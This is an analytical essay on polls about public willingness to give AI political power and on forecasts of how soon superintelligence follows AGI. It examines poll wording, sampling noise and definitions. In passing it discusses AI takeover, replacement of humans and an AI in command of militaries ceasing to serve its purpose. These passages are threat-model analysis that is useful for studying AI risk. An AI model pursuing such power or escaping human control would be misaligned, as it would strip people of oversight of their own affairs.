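# Public willingness to hand civilisation over to AI, and the expectation that superintelligence will soon follow AGI

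## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Two attitudes towards advanced artificial intelligence (AI) affect how much danger people see in it. Some people are ready to let AI systems run public affairs, or even carry on civilisation in humanity's place. And some people, many of them in the AI industry, expect machines far more capable than any human to arrive soon after machines that match us. A person can hold either view without the other.

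Some young Americans say they would hand political power to AI. Rasmussen Reports, a polling firm, and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 between October 31 and November 2, 2025. According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41% would support taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, 49% would oppose it, and 10% were not sure.

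One forecast that superintelligence will follow quickly comes from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He gave a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of AI being able to do all of a leading lab's coding, and a 30% chance that it arrives within one year. Coding is only part of what humans do, so this interval does not start at human-level AI. But if human-level AI comes after the coding milestone, the step from there to superintelligence must be shorter than the interval Lifland forecast.

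The pollsters asked about policy decisions in one country, and people with quite different attitudes could have answered "yes". The 41% therefore doesn't prove that many people are relaxed about AI taking over.

### AGI, ASI and the gap between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The gap is the time between the first AGI and the first ASI.

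Other sources define AGI and superintelligence differently, and some barely distinguish them. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably, which leaves no gap to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, counts a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, requires less of AGI and much more of artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as ASI, a system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology,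 and do so perhaps ten times faster.

The AI Futures Project sets a lower threshold for ASI. Its ASI must exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap in ability between the best humans and the median professional. A system at expert level in all areas is an AGI by the definition at the start of this passage, but Genewein and colleagues would place it well past AGI, on the way to ASI. Two forecasters using different definitions could therefore agree on when every machine will arrive and still report very different gaps between AGI and ASI.

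People also disagree about when the gap between AGI and superintelligence starts. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". If they are right, the gap has already started. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

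Takeoff is the stretch of AI progress from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. This feedback is the main reason to expect a fast takeoff, but "fast" has no fixed meaning. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it only for a takeoff lasting minutes to days, and called a takeoff lasting months or years moderate. Lifland counts anything under a year as fast.

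Even a precise number can mislead if its endpoints differ from those of the claim being tested. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, uses a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed. That period begins when AI automates the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain, which is at about the point where AGI begins, or somewhat beyond it. Most of the 18 months therefore comes before the gap between AGI and superintelligence, so the figure is not an estimate of that gap's length.

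### Handover and replacement

Handover means that people choose to give AI systems lasting authority over major decisions, either in one act or gradually. Replacement means that AI systems carry on civilisation after humans have died out or lost all say in it.

Accepting handover does not commit anyone to accepting replacement, and another question from the same poll makes this plain. The wording, which Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives in full, asked whether respondents would let an advanced AI system control all of the world's largest militaries, for the express purpose of reducing the number of people who die from war. It is hard to think of a bigger handover. Yet a respondent who says yes for the stated reason does so because they want humans to go on living, and replacement would defeat the whole point of the proposal. (Whether the arrangement would in fact stay safe is another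 matter. A person can want only the handover and get the replacement anyway, if the system in command of every large army stops serving the purpose for which people installed it.)

Handover also comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at a higher one. A city council that lets an AI draw up bus timetables gives away a low-level choice, which is much less than it would give away by letting an AI decide what public transport is for, with no way to take the decision back. The Rasmussen question about policy decisions doesn't specify who would set the goals or whether voters could reverse the arrangement, so two people who both answered "support" may have pictured quite different governments.

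Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, with no single takeover. It can be hard to distinguish from a gradual handover that people knowingly make, because each transfer may be voluntary. The difference is that people may not have chosen, or even noticed, the combined effect.

### Four states that look like calm

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned that humans might lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) includes a reaction from the journalist Jemele Hill, who was reminded of the point in a disaster movie where a scientist warns of a meteor and everyone keeps making grocery lists. Her comparison fairly describes how things look from outside, but at least four states of mind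 are compatible with carrying on as usual.

Approval is the view that AI rule, or an AI successor, would be good. It can be enthusiastic or grudging. Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland Institute's centre for emerging issues, interpreted the approval in the poll as grudging. He thought many young voters saw existing institutions as so broken that an AI could hardly do worse.

Indifference means having no stake in the outcome, because it seems too remote, because it will affect somebody else, or because the person does not much mind who governs.

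A resigned person may intensely dislike the prospect and still do nothing, because they think nobody can stop it. In IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026), Wang criticises a similar attitude in his own industry, a "particular form of lazy thinking" in which people assume that ASI is inevitable and safety is the only problem to solve. Wang thinks superintelligence is arriving, but he rejects handing society over to it and wants the industry to leave its default path.

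Disbelief is the view that it will not happen, or not soon enough to worry about. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the reasoning in debates about AI risk, records ten speakers who saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. One argument in the catalogue is that true general intelligence may need major breakthroughs beyond current methods. Another is that developers learn more at each stage and can add guardrails as they go.

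The table shows how a person in each state would probably answer three common types of poll question. The entries follow from the definitions and are not findings.

| State | Would you support giving AI this power? | How likely is it to happen? | Does it worry you? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Support | Any answer | Little or not at all |
| Indifference | Not sure, or a mild answer either way | Not sure | No |
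| Resignation | Oppose | Likely | Often yes |
| Disbelief | Either, since nothing seems to be at stake | Unlikely | No |

Both Rasmussen questions include the phrase "If AI continues to improve", which asks people to suppose something they may not expect. Disbelievers can easily say yes to a hypothetical proposal, so some of the apparent support for handover could come from people who think it will never be offered. Resignation causes the opposite confusion, because resigned people seem calm in daily life but alarmed in a poll. A poll that asked only about worry would not distinguish between approval, indifference and disbelief.

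It matters which state is common, because different things would change each one. News of a capable new model may end disbelief without affecting approval. Proof that governments can enforce a limit on AI would give a resigned person a reason to act, but would not matter to someone who does not care. One person can also hold several of these states at once. A voter might approve of AI budgeting, feel resigned about AI at work and disbelieve in superintelligence. But nobody can coherently expect ASI within a few years and also disbelieve in it, so expecting a short gap between AGI and ASI rules out disbelief as a source of calm and leaves the other three possible.

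### Why the length of the gap matters

People mostly find the faults in a new technology by using it. If an AGI gave subtly bad advice, or pursued something other than what its makers intended, this might become clear only over months of work, and its makers would then need more months to trace the cause and test a fix. If ASI is ten years away, there is time to repeat this cycle, but if it is one year away, the successor may already be in training, perhaps with the faulty system's help, before anyone understands what went wrong.

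Repair also competes for chips, which a lab can use to serve customers, build stronger models or make models safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that chips used for one of these jobs are not available for the others. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into stronger models and 5% into safety. If its stock of chips stays constant, the safety share over 18 months equals less than one month of the lab's entire capacity, compared with nine months for building stronger models. A longer period or a larger share would allow more safety research. AI might speed up safety research too, and then the length of the period would matter less than the balance between the two kinds of work.

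Collective decisions are harder to speed up. Faster AI does not make parliaments or international talks move faster, and rival governments need time to learn whether they can trust each other's promises. Optimists accept this as much as pessimists do. *Why They Disagree* includes the reassuring argument that, without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe early signs of AGI, debate them and respond. This argument is only as reliable as the forecast that takeoff will not be fast.

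Some of the people building these systems now want to slow the last stage of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman have called for AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In a podcast released on December 6, 2026, Altman said his confidence that unrestrained self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high" and that its speed would need limits (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

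A long gap between AGI and superintelligence would not by itself make anyone safe. In the model behind *Agreements Have a Clock*, hazards add up over time, so extra years alongside dangerous systems add risk. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control of things they care about to AI far below the level of superintelligence. The extra years are worth having if people use them to find and fix problems.

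### What each kind of evidence can show

Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and none of them settles the matter alone.

- Polls show how many people pick a given answer to a given wording, but seldom why they picked it or what they would do if the offer were real.
- Psychological experiments can establish that changing one thing shifts people's attitudes, which still leaves open whether that thing explains the mood of the public outside the laboratory.
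- Behaviour with deployed AI reveals what people delegate when the result affects them, though someone who lets a chatbot plan the household budget has not agreed to let one govern.
- The arguments of people who welcome an AI successor let a reader judge whether approval has good reasons behind it; they are no guide to how many people approve.
- Models of AI progress work out what follows from stated assumptions about how AI speeds up its own improvement, and they are no firmer than those assumptions, many of which the AI Futures Project openly describes as intuitive guesses.
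- Forecasts and expert surveys record what informed people expect and how their expectations move, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which anyone could check the forecasters' accuracy.

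## Polls on giving AI power over public decisions

Much of the evidence for a relaxed public comes from polls. The Rasmussen and Heartland survey of young voters included blunter questions about handover than most, covering policy decisions, command of the largest militaries and constitutional rights. In that survey, 36% supported and 56% opposed revising the US Constitution so that an advanced AI system could determine the rights of individuals and families, including rights to speech, religious practice and property. On giving AI command of the militaries, 35% were in favour and 56% against.

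Each proposal had more opponents than supporters, and the opponents felt more strongly. On policy decisions, 20% were strongly in favour and 34% strongly against.

The detailed breakdown from Rasmussen Reports shows a wide split by ideology. Each cell gives the percentage in support, then the percentage opposed.

| Proposal | All | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls most policy decisions | 41 / 49 | 55 / 40 | 45 / 45 | 28 / 65 |
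| AI determines individual rights | 36 / 56 | 50 / 44 | 34 / 57 | 25 / 69 |
| AI controls the largest militaries | 35 / 56 | 49 / 45 | 33 / 56 | 24 / 72 |

Conservatives were about twice as likely as liberals to support each proposal, but party made little difference, with 46% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats supporting AI control of policy. Even within this young sample, support differed widely by age, at 53% among people aged 25 to 29 and 27% among those aged 35 to 39. It was 59% among Hispanic respondents, 49% among Black respondents and 33% among white respondents.

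Support also falls surprisingly little as the stakes rise. Putting AI in command of every large army would give it far more power, and be far more dangerous, than letting it control domestic policy, but support was only six points lower. Respondents who weighed each proposal separately would probably have distinguished more sharply between them, so the answers look more like a general mood about AI and institutions, or a habit of saying yes, than three considered judgements.

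### Legislators and algorithms in other countries

In 2019, a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, from Spain's IE University. Two years later, the university's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* put support at 51% among Europeans and 31% among Britons.

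The two figures come from different questions, so they don't show a trend. In 2021 the researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, as NBC Washington reported. This question combined two proposals, and a yes doesn't reveal which one the respondent liked. A voter who thinks parliament is too big and too expensive has a reason to say yes whatever they think of AI. The proposal also kept some human members, though the university's headline could easily lead a reader to think that none would remain.

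Support varied widely between countries. NBC Washington reported 75% support in China and 60% opposition in the United States. In Europe, Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reported opposition of 69% in the United Kingdom, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. Since most Germans and Dutch people were opposed, support must have been well above half in some other European countries. Younger adults were keener here too, and The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* put support above 60% among Europeans aged 25 to 34. All these respondents answered more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so few had any experience of the kind of AI that a respondent would now have in mind.

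*A global snapshot of trust and AI* gives more recent international figures from the "Global Dialogues" about AI that the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, regularly runs online. It covers rounds held between March and August 2025, with roughly a thousand people in each. Participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives and more than faith or community leaders. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher. Participants did not have the same trust in the companies that make the chatbots.

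CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) quotes the Collective Intelligence Project as finding in these dialogues that 58% trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37% think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. But in the organisation's own *Democracy and AI*, 58% is the share who think AI could make better decisions than their "local elected representatives". The organisation may have got 58% on both questions, or it may have attached one result to the wrong question. Until that is clear, 37% is the safer figure for willingness to let AI decide, because the write-up of the later round gives the exact result (36.6%) and the sample.

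People are also more willing to share power with AI than to hand it over. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of the sample approved of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. It also discusses whether people who would give AI a chance in theory do so in practice. Self-described AI politicians have appeared in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan, but they got more press coverage than electoral support. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell from one election to the next, and in 2022 it received only 516 votes. This is a weak test, since voters may have avoided a fringe candidate because it could not win. Still, novelty should have helped most at the first attempt, and even then few people voted for it.

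### Majorities for human control

In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. The answers, which Teslo set out in *Building an unpopular world* (2026), were mostly hostile:

- 68% want humans to make all major decisions.
- 67% view an AI-run future negatively.
- 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
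- 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing.
- 45% want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.

Teslo reads the result as a rejection of AI that had gone right, because the scenarios did not include extinction or rogue machines. Her reading may be slightly too strong, since a respondent who hears "a world run by superintelligent AI" can imagine it going wrong even if the pollster doesn't mention that possibility. But the absence of those scenarios does make it harder to dismiss the answers as a reaction to frightening questions.

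In the poll, 59% rejected a world run by AI. The other 41% (by coincidence the same figure as in the Rasmussen survey) include everyone who was unsure, so they should not all be counted as supporters. On a related question in the same poll, about a world without work, 65% were opposed, 15% were unsure and 20% were in favour.

A second autumn poll came from the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). While 64% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. The question about control is easy to agree with, since respondents give nothing up by calling something important, and someone who wants AI to run the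 tax office could still want people to be able to switch it off. The result is therefore better evidence that people care about control than that they would refuse any particular handover.

Researchers at Rutgers University came closer to asking about actual transfers of authority. For their National AI Opinion Monitor, they asked 5,154 US adults in July 2026 what part AI should play in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision in any of these areas. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would not let it play any part. If a person made the decision, 34% would let AI help with hiring and 26% with parole.

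The Rutgers result came as respondents' use of AI was rising. In the survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Among daily users, 48% described themselves as worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% among adults in general. Two smaller surveys also found limited trust in AI's judgement. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, in which 22.3% agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision and about 53% disagreed. In a spring survey of 1,099 US adult citizens by YouGov (2026), 23% trusted AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to make ethical decisions, and 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased decisions.

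The longest series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a non-profit think tank, has run since 2021. It covers sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences of its own. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) describes the first wave, which had 1,232 respondents and 86 questions, ranging from whether AI can have a mind to whether governments should ban work on sentient machines. Researchers have kept the wording constant, so answers can be compared over time.

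In the 2026 wave, 85% wanted sentient AI to be subservient to human beings, up from roughly 80% in 2021, according to Gault's *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026). The share who believe that sentient machines will harm humans rose faster over those five years, from 69% to more than 82%, while the share who think AI deserves respect fell from around 75% to 63%. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. It reached 66% in 2024, and Gault gives 68.9% for 2026.

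Pauketat and colleagues exclude people who chose "no opinion" when they calculate these percentages, so the shares of all adults would be somewhat lower. The percentages also concern the status of AI more than its powers, since someone can want AI to be a servant and still want it to write the budget. The rise over five years is more informative than the level, because neither problem would produce it.

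### How the wording changes the answer

Age alone does not convincingly explain why two-fifths of young voters support AI control of public policy when more than two-thirds of adults want humans to make all major decisions. The difference between the two groups could be part of the answer, but young Americans do not seem especially relaxed about AI in general. In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune reported, adults under 30 expressed more concern than those over 60. Eom and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 25 were the most likely of any age group to call AI very risky for society (57.4%, against 44.1% of those aged 65 and over). In 2026 Gallup recorded a marked shift towards scepticism among young adults on several measures. Young people could still support AI control if they consider AI risky but politicians worse.

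Respondents to the Rasmussen question read a one-sided introduction before they reached the proposal. They first read that advances in AI and data collection had led some people to suggest a more influential role for AI in society, with no opposing suggestion. They then read that "many Americans are unhappy" with the effectiveness of federal and state officials, agencies and politicians. This brings a grievance to mind immediately before the choice and frames the proposal as a remedy for it. The question about rights opens similarly, by citing dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court.

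The next part of the question was the condition that AI continues to improve, which lets respondents picture a system much better than any they have used. The proposal was to "take power away from most human lawmakers", a phrase that would put some people off, so the wording did not push respondents entirely in one direction. Readers of the press coverage could not easily judge the wording. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question from "If AI continues to improve" onwards, leaving out the two sentences about AI's growing role and unhappy Americans.

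Rasmussen did not ask half of its sample the question without the preamble, so nobody can say how many points the preamble added. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey in which Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,023 adults a more neutral question. It asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role at all in each of several areas, including governing the country, weather forecasting and matchmaking. Respondents could also answer "not sure", and the question included no complaint about institutions. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 60% said AI should have no role in decisions about governing the country.

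If 60% of adults refuse AI any role in governing, at most 40% would accept even a small one, and that 40% includes people who are unsure. Control of most policy decisions is a much larger role, so support for it should be well below 40%. Yet support was 41% in the Rasmussen survey, which had a younger sample. Either young voters differ from other adults on this subject far more than on other questions about AI, or the wording and the sample raised the figure.

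The Collective Intelligence Project's ninth dialogue gives the clearest evidence that wording affects the answers, because it put different questions to the same 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of these participants, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves.

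The two results differ tenfold within one sample. The first question invites a comparison with politicians, so agreement may express little more than a low opinion of them. The second offers several arrangements, including one in which people make the decision themselves. The answers to it do not show a reluctance specific to AI, because only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf. Most participants did not want to delegate to anyone. Some delegation is unavoidable in a large country, and a question that offers direct participation as an alternative will make every kind of government look unpopular, including the kind people already live under.

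The organisation also tested whether people refused because they doubted AI's competence. Asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% of participants still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never decide criminal sentences. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a German experiment from 2020 that found a similar pattern. People consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions in public administration as illegitimate, and were more accepting when AI supported human officials.

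Arranged by how much AI would get and what people could have instead, the results look far less contradictory.

| What respondents considered | Who answered | Share favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a quarter of the weight in decisions | Sample in a 2024 study | Over 60% |
| Fewer members of parliament, with AI in the freed seats | Europeans, 2021 | 51% |
| AI controls most policy decisions, after a preamble on unhappiness with officials | US likely voters under 40, 2025 | 41% |
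| AI could decide better than elected representatives | People in 69 countries, ninth Global Dialogue | 36.6% |
| Generative AI can decide rightly without supervision | US adults, 2025 | 22.3% |
| AI makes the final call on jobs, loans or parole | US adults, 2026 | Under 10% |
| AI decides community matters, with other arrangements on offer | People in 69 countries, ninth Global Dialogue | 3.7% |

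Support is highest where AI shares power or where the alternative is politicians, and lowest where respondents can choose to have AI help without making decisions. This ranking is rough because the samples differ.

### The dispute over Blue Rose

Wording can also exaggerate hostility to AI, and Blue Rose has faced this accusation. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, attacked an earlier Blue Rose Research report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* called it a Democratic Party messaging document with leading questions, emotive framing and selective headline figures. Blue Rose does not seem to have published a reply, but readers can check the complaints against the report itself.

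Some criticisms of the poll hold up. One question made respondents choose between helping American workers who lose their jobs, even if this limits what tech companies earn, and supporting tech companies, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Fifty-eight percent chose the workers, but someone who thinks AI will make most workers better off had no suitable answer. The report also has a partisan purpose. It ends with experiments on which videos increase support for Democrats, and its sample script claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says this number has no credible empirical basis.

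ITIF's other complaints are weaker. It says that Blue Rose primed people with talk of an economy rigged for the elite. But the question about rigging also offered the view that things are mostly fair, and Blue Rose asked it in December 2025, in a separate survey from its AI questions, which date from January and March 2026. ITIF also accuses the firm of burying a balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, beneath the alarming finding that 69% think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. But the two results appear side by side in the report, next to a third that ITIF leaves out, in which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole.

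The 69% comes from a question about whether AI would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans. Only 17% answered that it would be beneficial. ITIF objects that this is a science-fiction hypothetical, which is a fair reason to be cautious about how firmly people hold their answers. The Rasmussen questions are equally hypothetical, so the same caution applies to them.

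ITIF was writing about a different set of questions, so this doesn't show that the November 2026 questions were biased, but it does justify relying less on Blue Rose's exact percentages. The broader finding doesn't depend on those percentages, because Pew, AP-NORC and the Rutgers researchers, who were not testing messages for a political party, all found that most people were unwilling to let AI govern or wanted humans to keep control.

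### Careless answers

Even a well-worded question can give a wrong result if some respondents do not read it. Many online polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign up through advertisements or social media and earn small rewards for completing surveys. Some members click through as fast as they can. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* calls them "bogus respondents" and shows how much they can distort poll results.

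In February 2022, Pew asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of respondents who identified as Hispanic said yes, though the true share rounds to zero. Pew suspects that some respondents misstate their age or ethnicity to get past screening questions, which would explain why false answers were more common in those groups.

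A second test concerned an opt-in survey from December 2023 that had caused alarm in the press. The survey found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the question with the same wording and format on its own panel, which it recruits by random sampling of home addresses, and found that 3% of adults under 30 agreed.

The Rasmussen survey has some of the same warning signs: a startling result, a young sample, and the highest support among Hispanic respondents. Rasmussen Reports interviewed people by telephone and online, so Pew's findings may apply to only part of the sample. The published margin of error of three points covers random sampling error but not insincere answers.

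A rough calculation shows how much careless answers could matter. Suppose that 20% of respondents answer at random and half of those choose "support". They contribute 10 percentage points of support. If the poll shows 35% support, as it did for control of the militaries, the other 25 points come from the 80% who answered sincerely, so real support would be about 31% (25 divided by 80). The same correction lowers the 41% support on policy decisions to 39%.

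Random noise therefore cannot explain the result, because it greatly inflates rare opinions but barely inflates common ones. If only 3% of people held a view, the same amount of noise would raise the measured share to over 12%, which is why survey questions about Holocaust denial and submarine licences produce such inflated figures.

But careless answers may not be evenly spread. Pew points out that people who are confused or have no opinion tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which is called acquiescence bias. If all of the careless 20% chose "support", then 35% would shrink to 19%, and 41% to 26%. Pew's work hints that lopsided errors do happen. In the same December 2023 poll, 48% of under-30s opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's own panel. If random answers split evenly, more than 90% of the young respondents would have had to answer at random to produce that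 gap. So either their careless answers leaned one way or the sample was unrepresentative in some other respect.

The Rasmussen data contain traces of something similar. Among people who said they had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 13% also said they strongly approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. A few may have changed their minds in a year, but "strongly approve" and Harris were each the first option listed, so people who always click the first option would also produce this result. The first option on AI was "strongly support", and the first on ideology was "very conservative". The survey would therefore count these people as conservatives who favour AI government, which might explain some of the gap between ideology and party.

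This is only a suspicion. Black and Hispanic Democrats who call themselves conservative could produce the same gap by answering sincerely, and Rasmussen may have varied the order of the answer options. Harris voters who strongly approved of Trump also make up only about 6% of the sample. If all of them had supported AI control of policy, removing them would lower support from 41% to about 37%. Careless respondents who happened to give consistent answers would remain in the data, and nobody can count them.

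Sample quality also affects the polls that found opposition. The Rutgers monitor used a nonprobability sample (one without random selection), which Rutgers University weighted to match the population. Noise spread evenly across the answers would make its majorities look smaller than they are, so such noise is no reason to doubt that most people are opposed. AIMS is more exposed to acquiescence (the tendency to agree with any statement), because its respondents agree or disagree with statements, many of them about harm, bans or subservience. Acquiescence could inflate the 85%, but it would hardly explain why agreement about harm has risen.

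The Collective Intelligence Project recruits through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and Pauketat and colleagues have tested how opinions on AI differ between Prolific and other panels. In late 2024 they put the AIMS questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific and to a sample of 1,099 from Ipsos and other commercial panels that was matched more closely to the census. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. People on Prolific saw less risk in AI, and 57% of them supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% in the other sample. They also had much more experience with AI, and 64% had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% in the other sample. Adjusting for such differences did not reliably eliminate the gap in opinions.

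The Global Dialogues probably understate public worry about AI if Prolific users elsewhere resemble the American ones. Two-thirds of the participants in the ninth round were under 35, and the organisation warns that the dialogue is not a nationally representative poll. Even in this group, which one would expect to be unusually comfortable with AI, only 3.7% wanted AI to decide for them.

### Support for handover, and the missing question about replacement

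When the wording is favourable, a sizeable minority of young American voters say they support a handover. The share might be as high as the 41% that Rasmussen reported, or nearer a quarter if a fifth of the sample were careless and inclined to say yes. Most American adults want people to keep control, especially when pollsters describe a specific decision or offer help from AI as an alternative. The evidence from outside the United States is older or less representative, and results range from 31% in Britain to 75% in China, too widely to treat "the public" as having one view.

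Pollsters have hardly asked whether people would accept AI replacing humans. The closest data comes from *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Respondents rated possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and "replacement" and "extinction" were among the top ones. This shows that many people see replacement as a drawback, but not how many would accept it or under what conditions. The minority in AIMS who did not agree that sentient AI should be subservient did not necessarily favour replacement either. Many of them may simply dislike the idea of owning a being with feelings, and a person can think an AI deserves its freedom without wanting it to replace humans.

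## Psychological explanations of calm, and the experiments that test them

Polls don't explain why a minority of people say they would hand power to AI, or why many who say they are worried still live as though nothing were about to change. Researchers and commentators have suggested at least six reasons. The prospect may seem unreal. People may think poorly of humanity or its governments, or see AI systems as descendants. They may find the risk so painful that they adopt a story that makes it bearable. They may also think the outcome is inevitable, or hope to gain from it personally. Some evidence bears on each explanation, but none of the experiments below asked people whether they would accept an AI successor.

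### The prospect seems distant or unreal

Psychological distance is how remote something seems in time, space, social connection or likelihood. If it explains people's calm about AI, they should expect powerful AI to arrive late or never, and making the prospect concrete should worry them more.

Most people do not think advanced AI is far off. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives the median forecasts from an earlier wave of the Sentience Institute's survey as two years to AGI and five years to ASI. These forecasts are rough, since the same respondents gave five years for "human-level AI", which means much the same as AGI. The polling firm Public First found that 55% of Americans expect AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. Outright disbelief in the danger is also rare, with only 10% of Americans telling YouGov that AI ending the human race is impossible.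 However, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction by the share of people concerned, well behind nuclear weapons and world war.

But people can give an early date for something and still find it remote. In the Public First poll, 44% said they had not known that leading AI labs were trying to build superintelligence. One argument in *Why They Disagree* is that people do not grasp the danger viscerally, and that they are complacent because no catastrophe has happened before.

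In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make remote risks feel close. They built a program in which a person and a language model write a story together about that person's life after some event. In one experiment (1,007 participants), the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to research training. In the other (894 participants), it was a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some participants read a ready-made story on the same issue, and others used the program to write about something unrelated.

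Participants who wrote about their own lives felt the risk was closer than those given the ready-made story, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. A shift of that size would move an average participant to about the 64th percentile of the comparison group. Views on policy changed less reliably. Compared with unrelated writing, support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could be chance.

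So distance dulls people's reactions to some risks, but reducing it doesn't always change what they want done. Neither experiment was about AI. The satellite experiment may be more relevant to AI, because few people have lived through either an attack on satellites or a loss of control over AI, though far more people already have opinions about AI than about attacks on satellites.

Unfamiliarity may matter among specialists too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts that asked about "scalable oversight", research into how people can supervise AI whose work they cannot easily check. Of those who knew the concept, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it. Learning about the problem may have changed some experts' minds, or those who were already worried may have been more likely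 to study it.

### What people find bad about extinction

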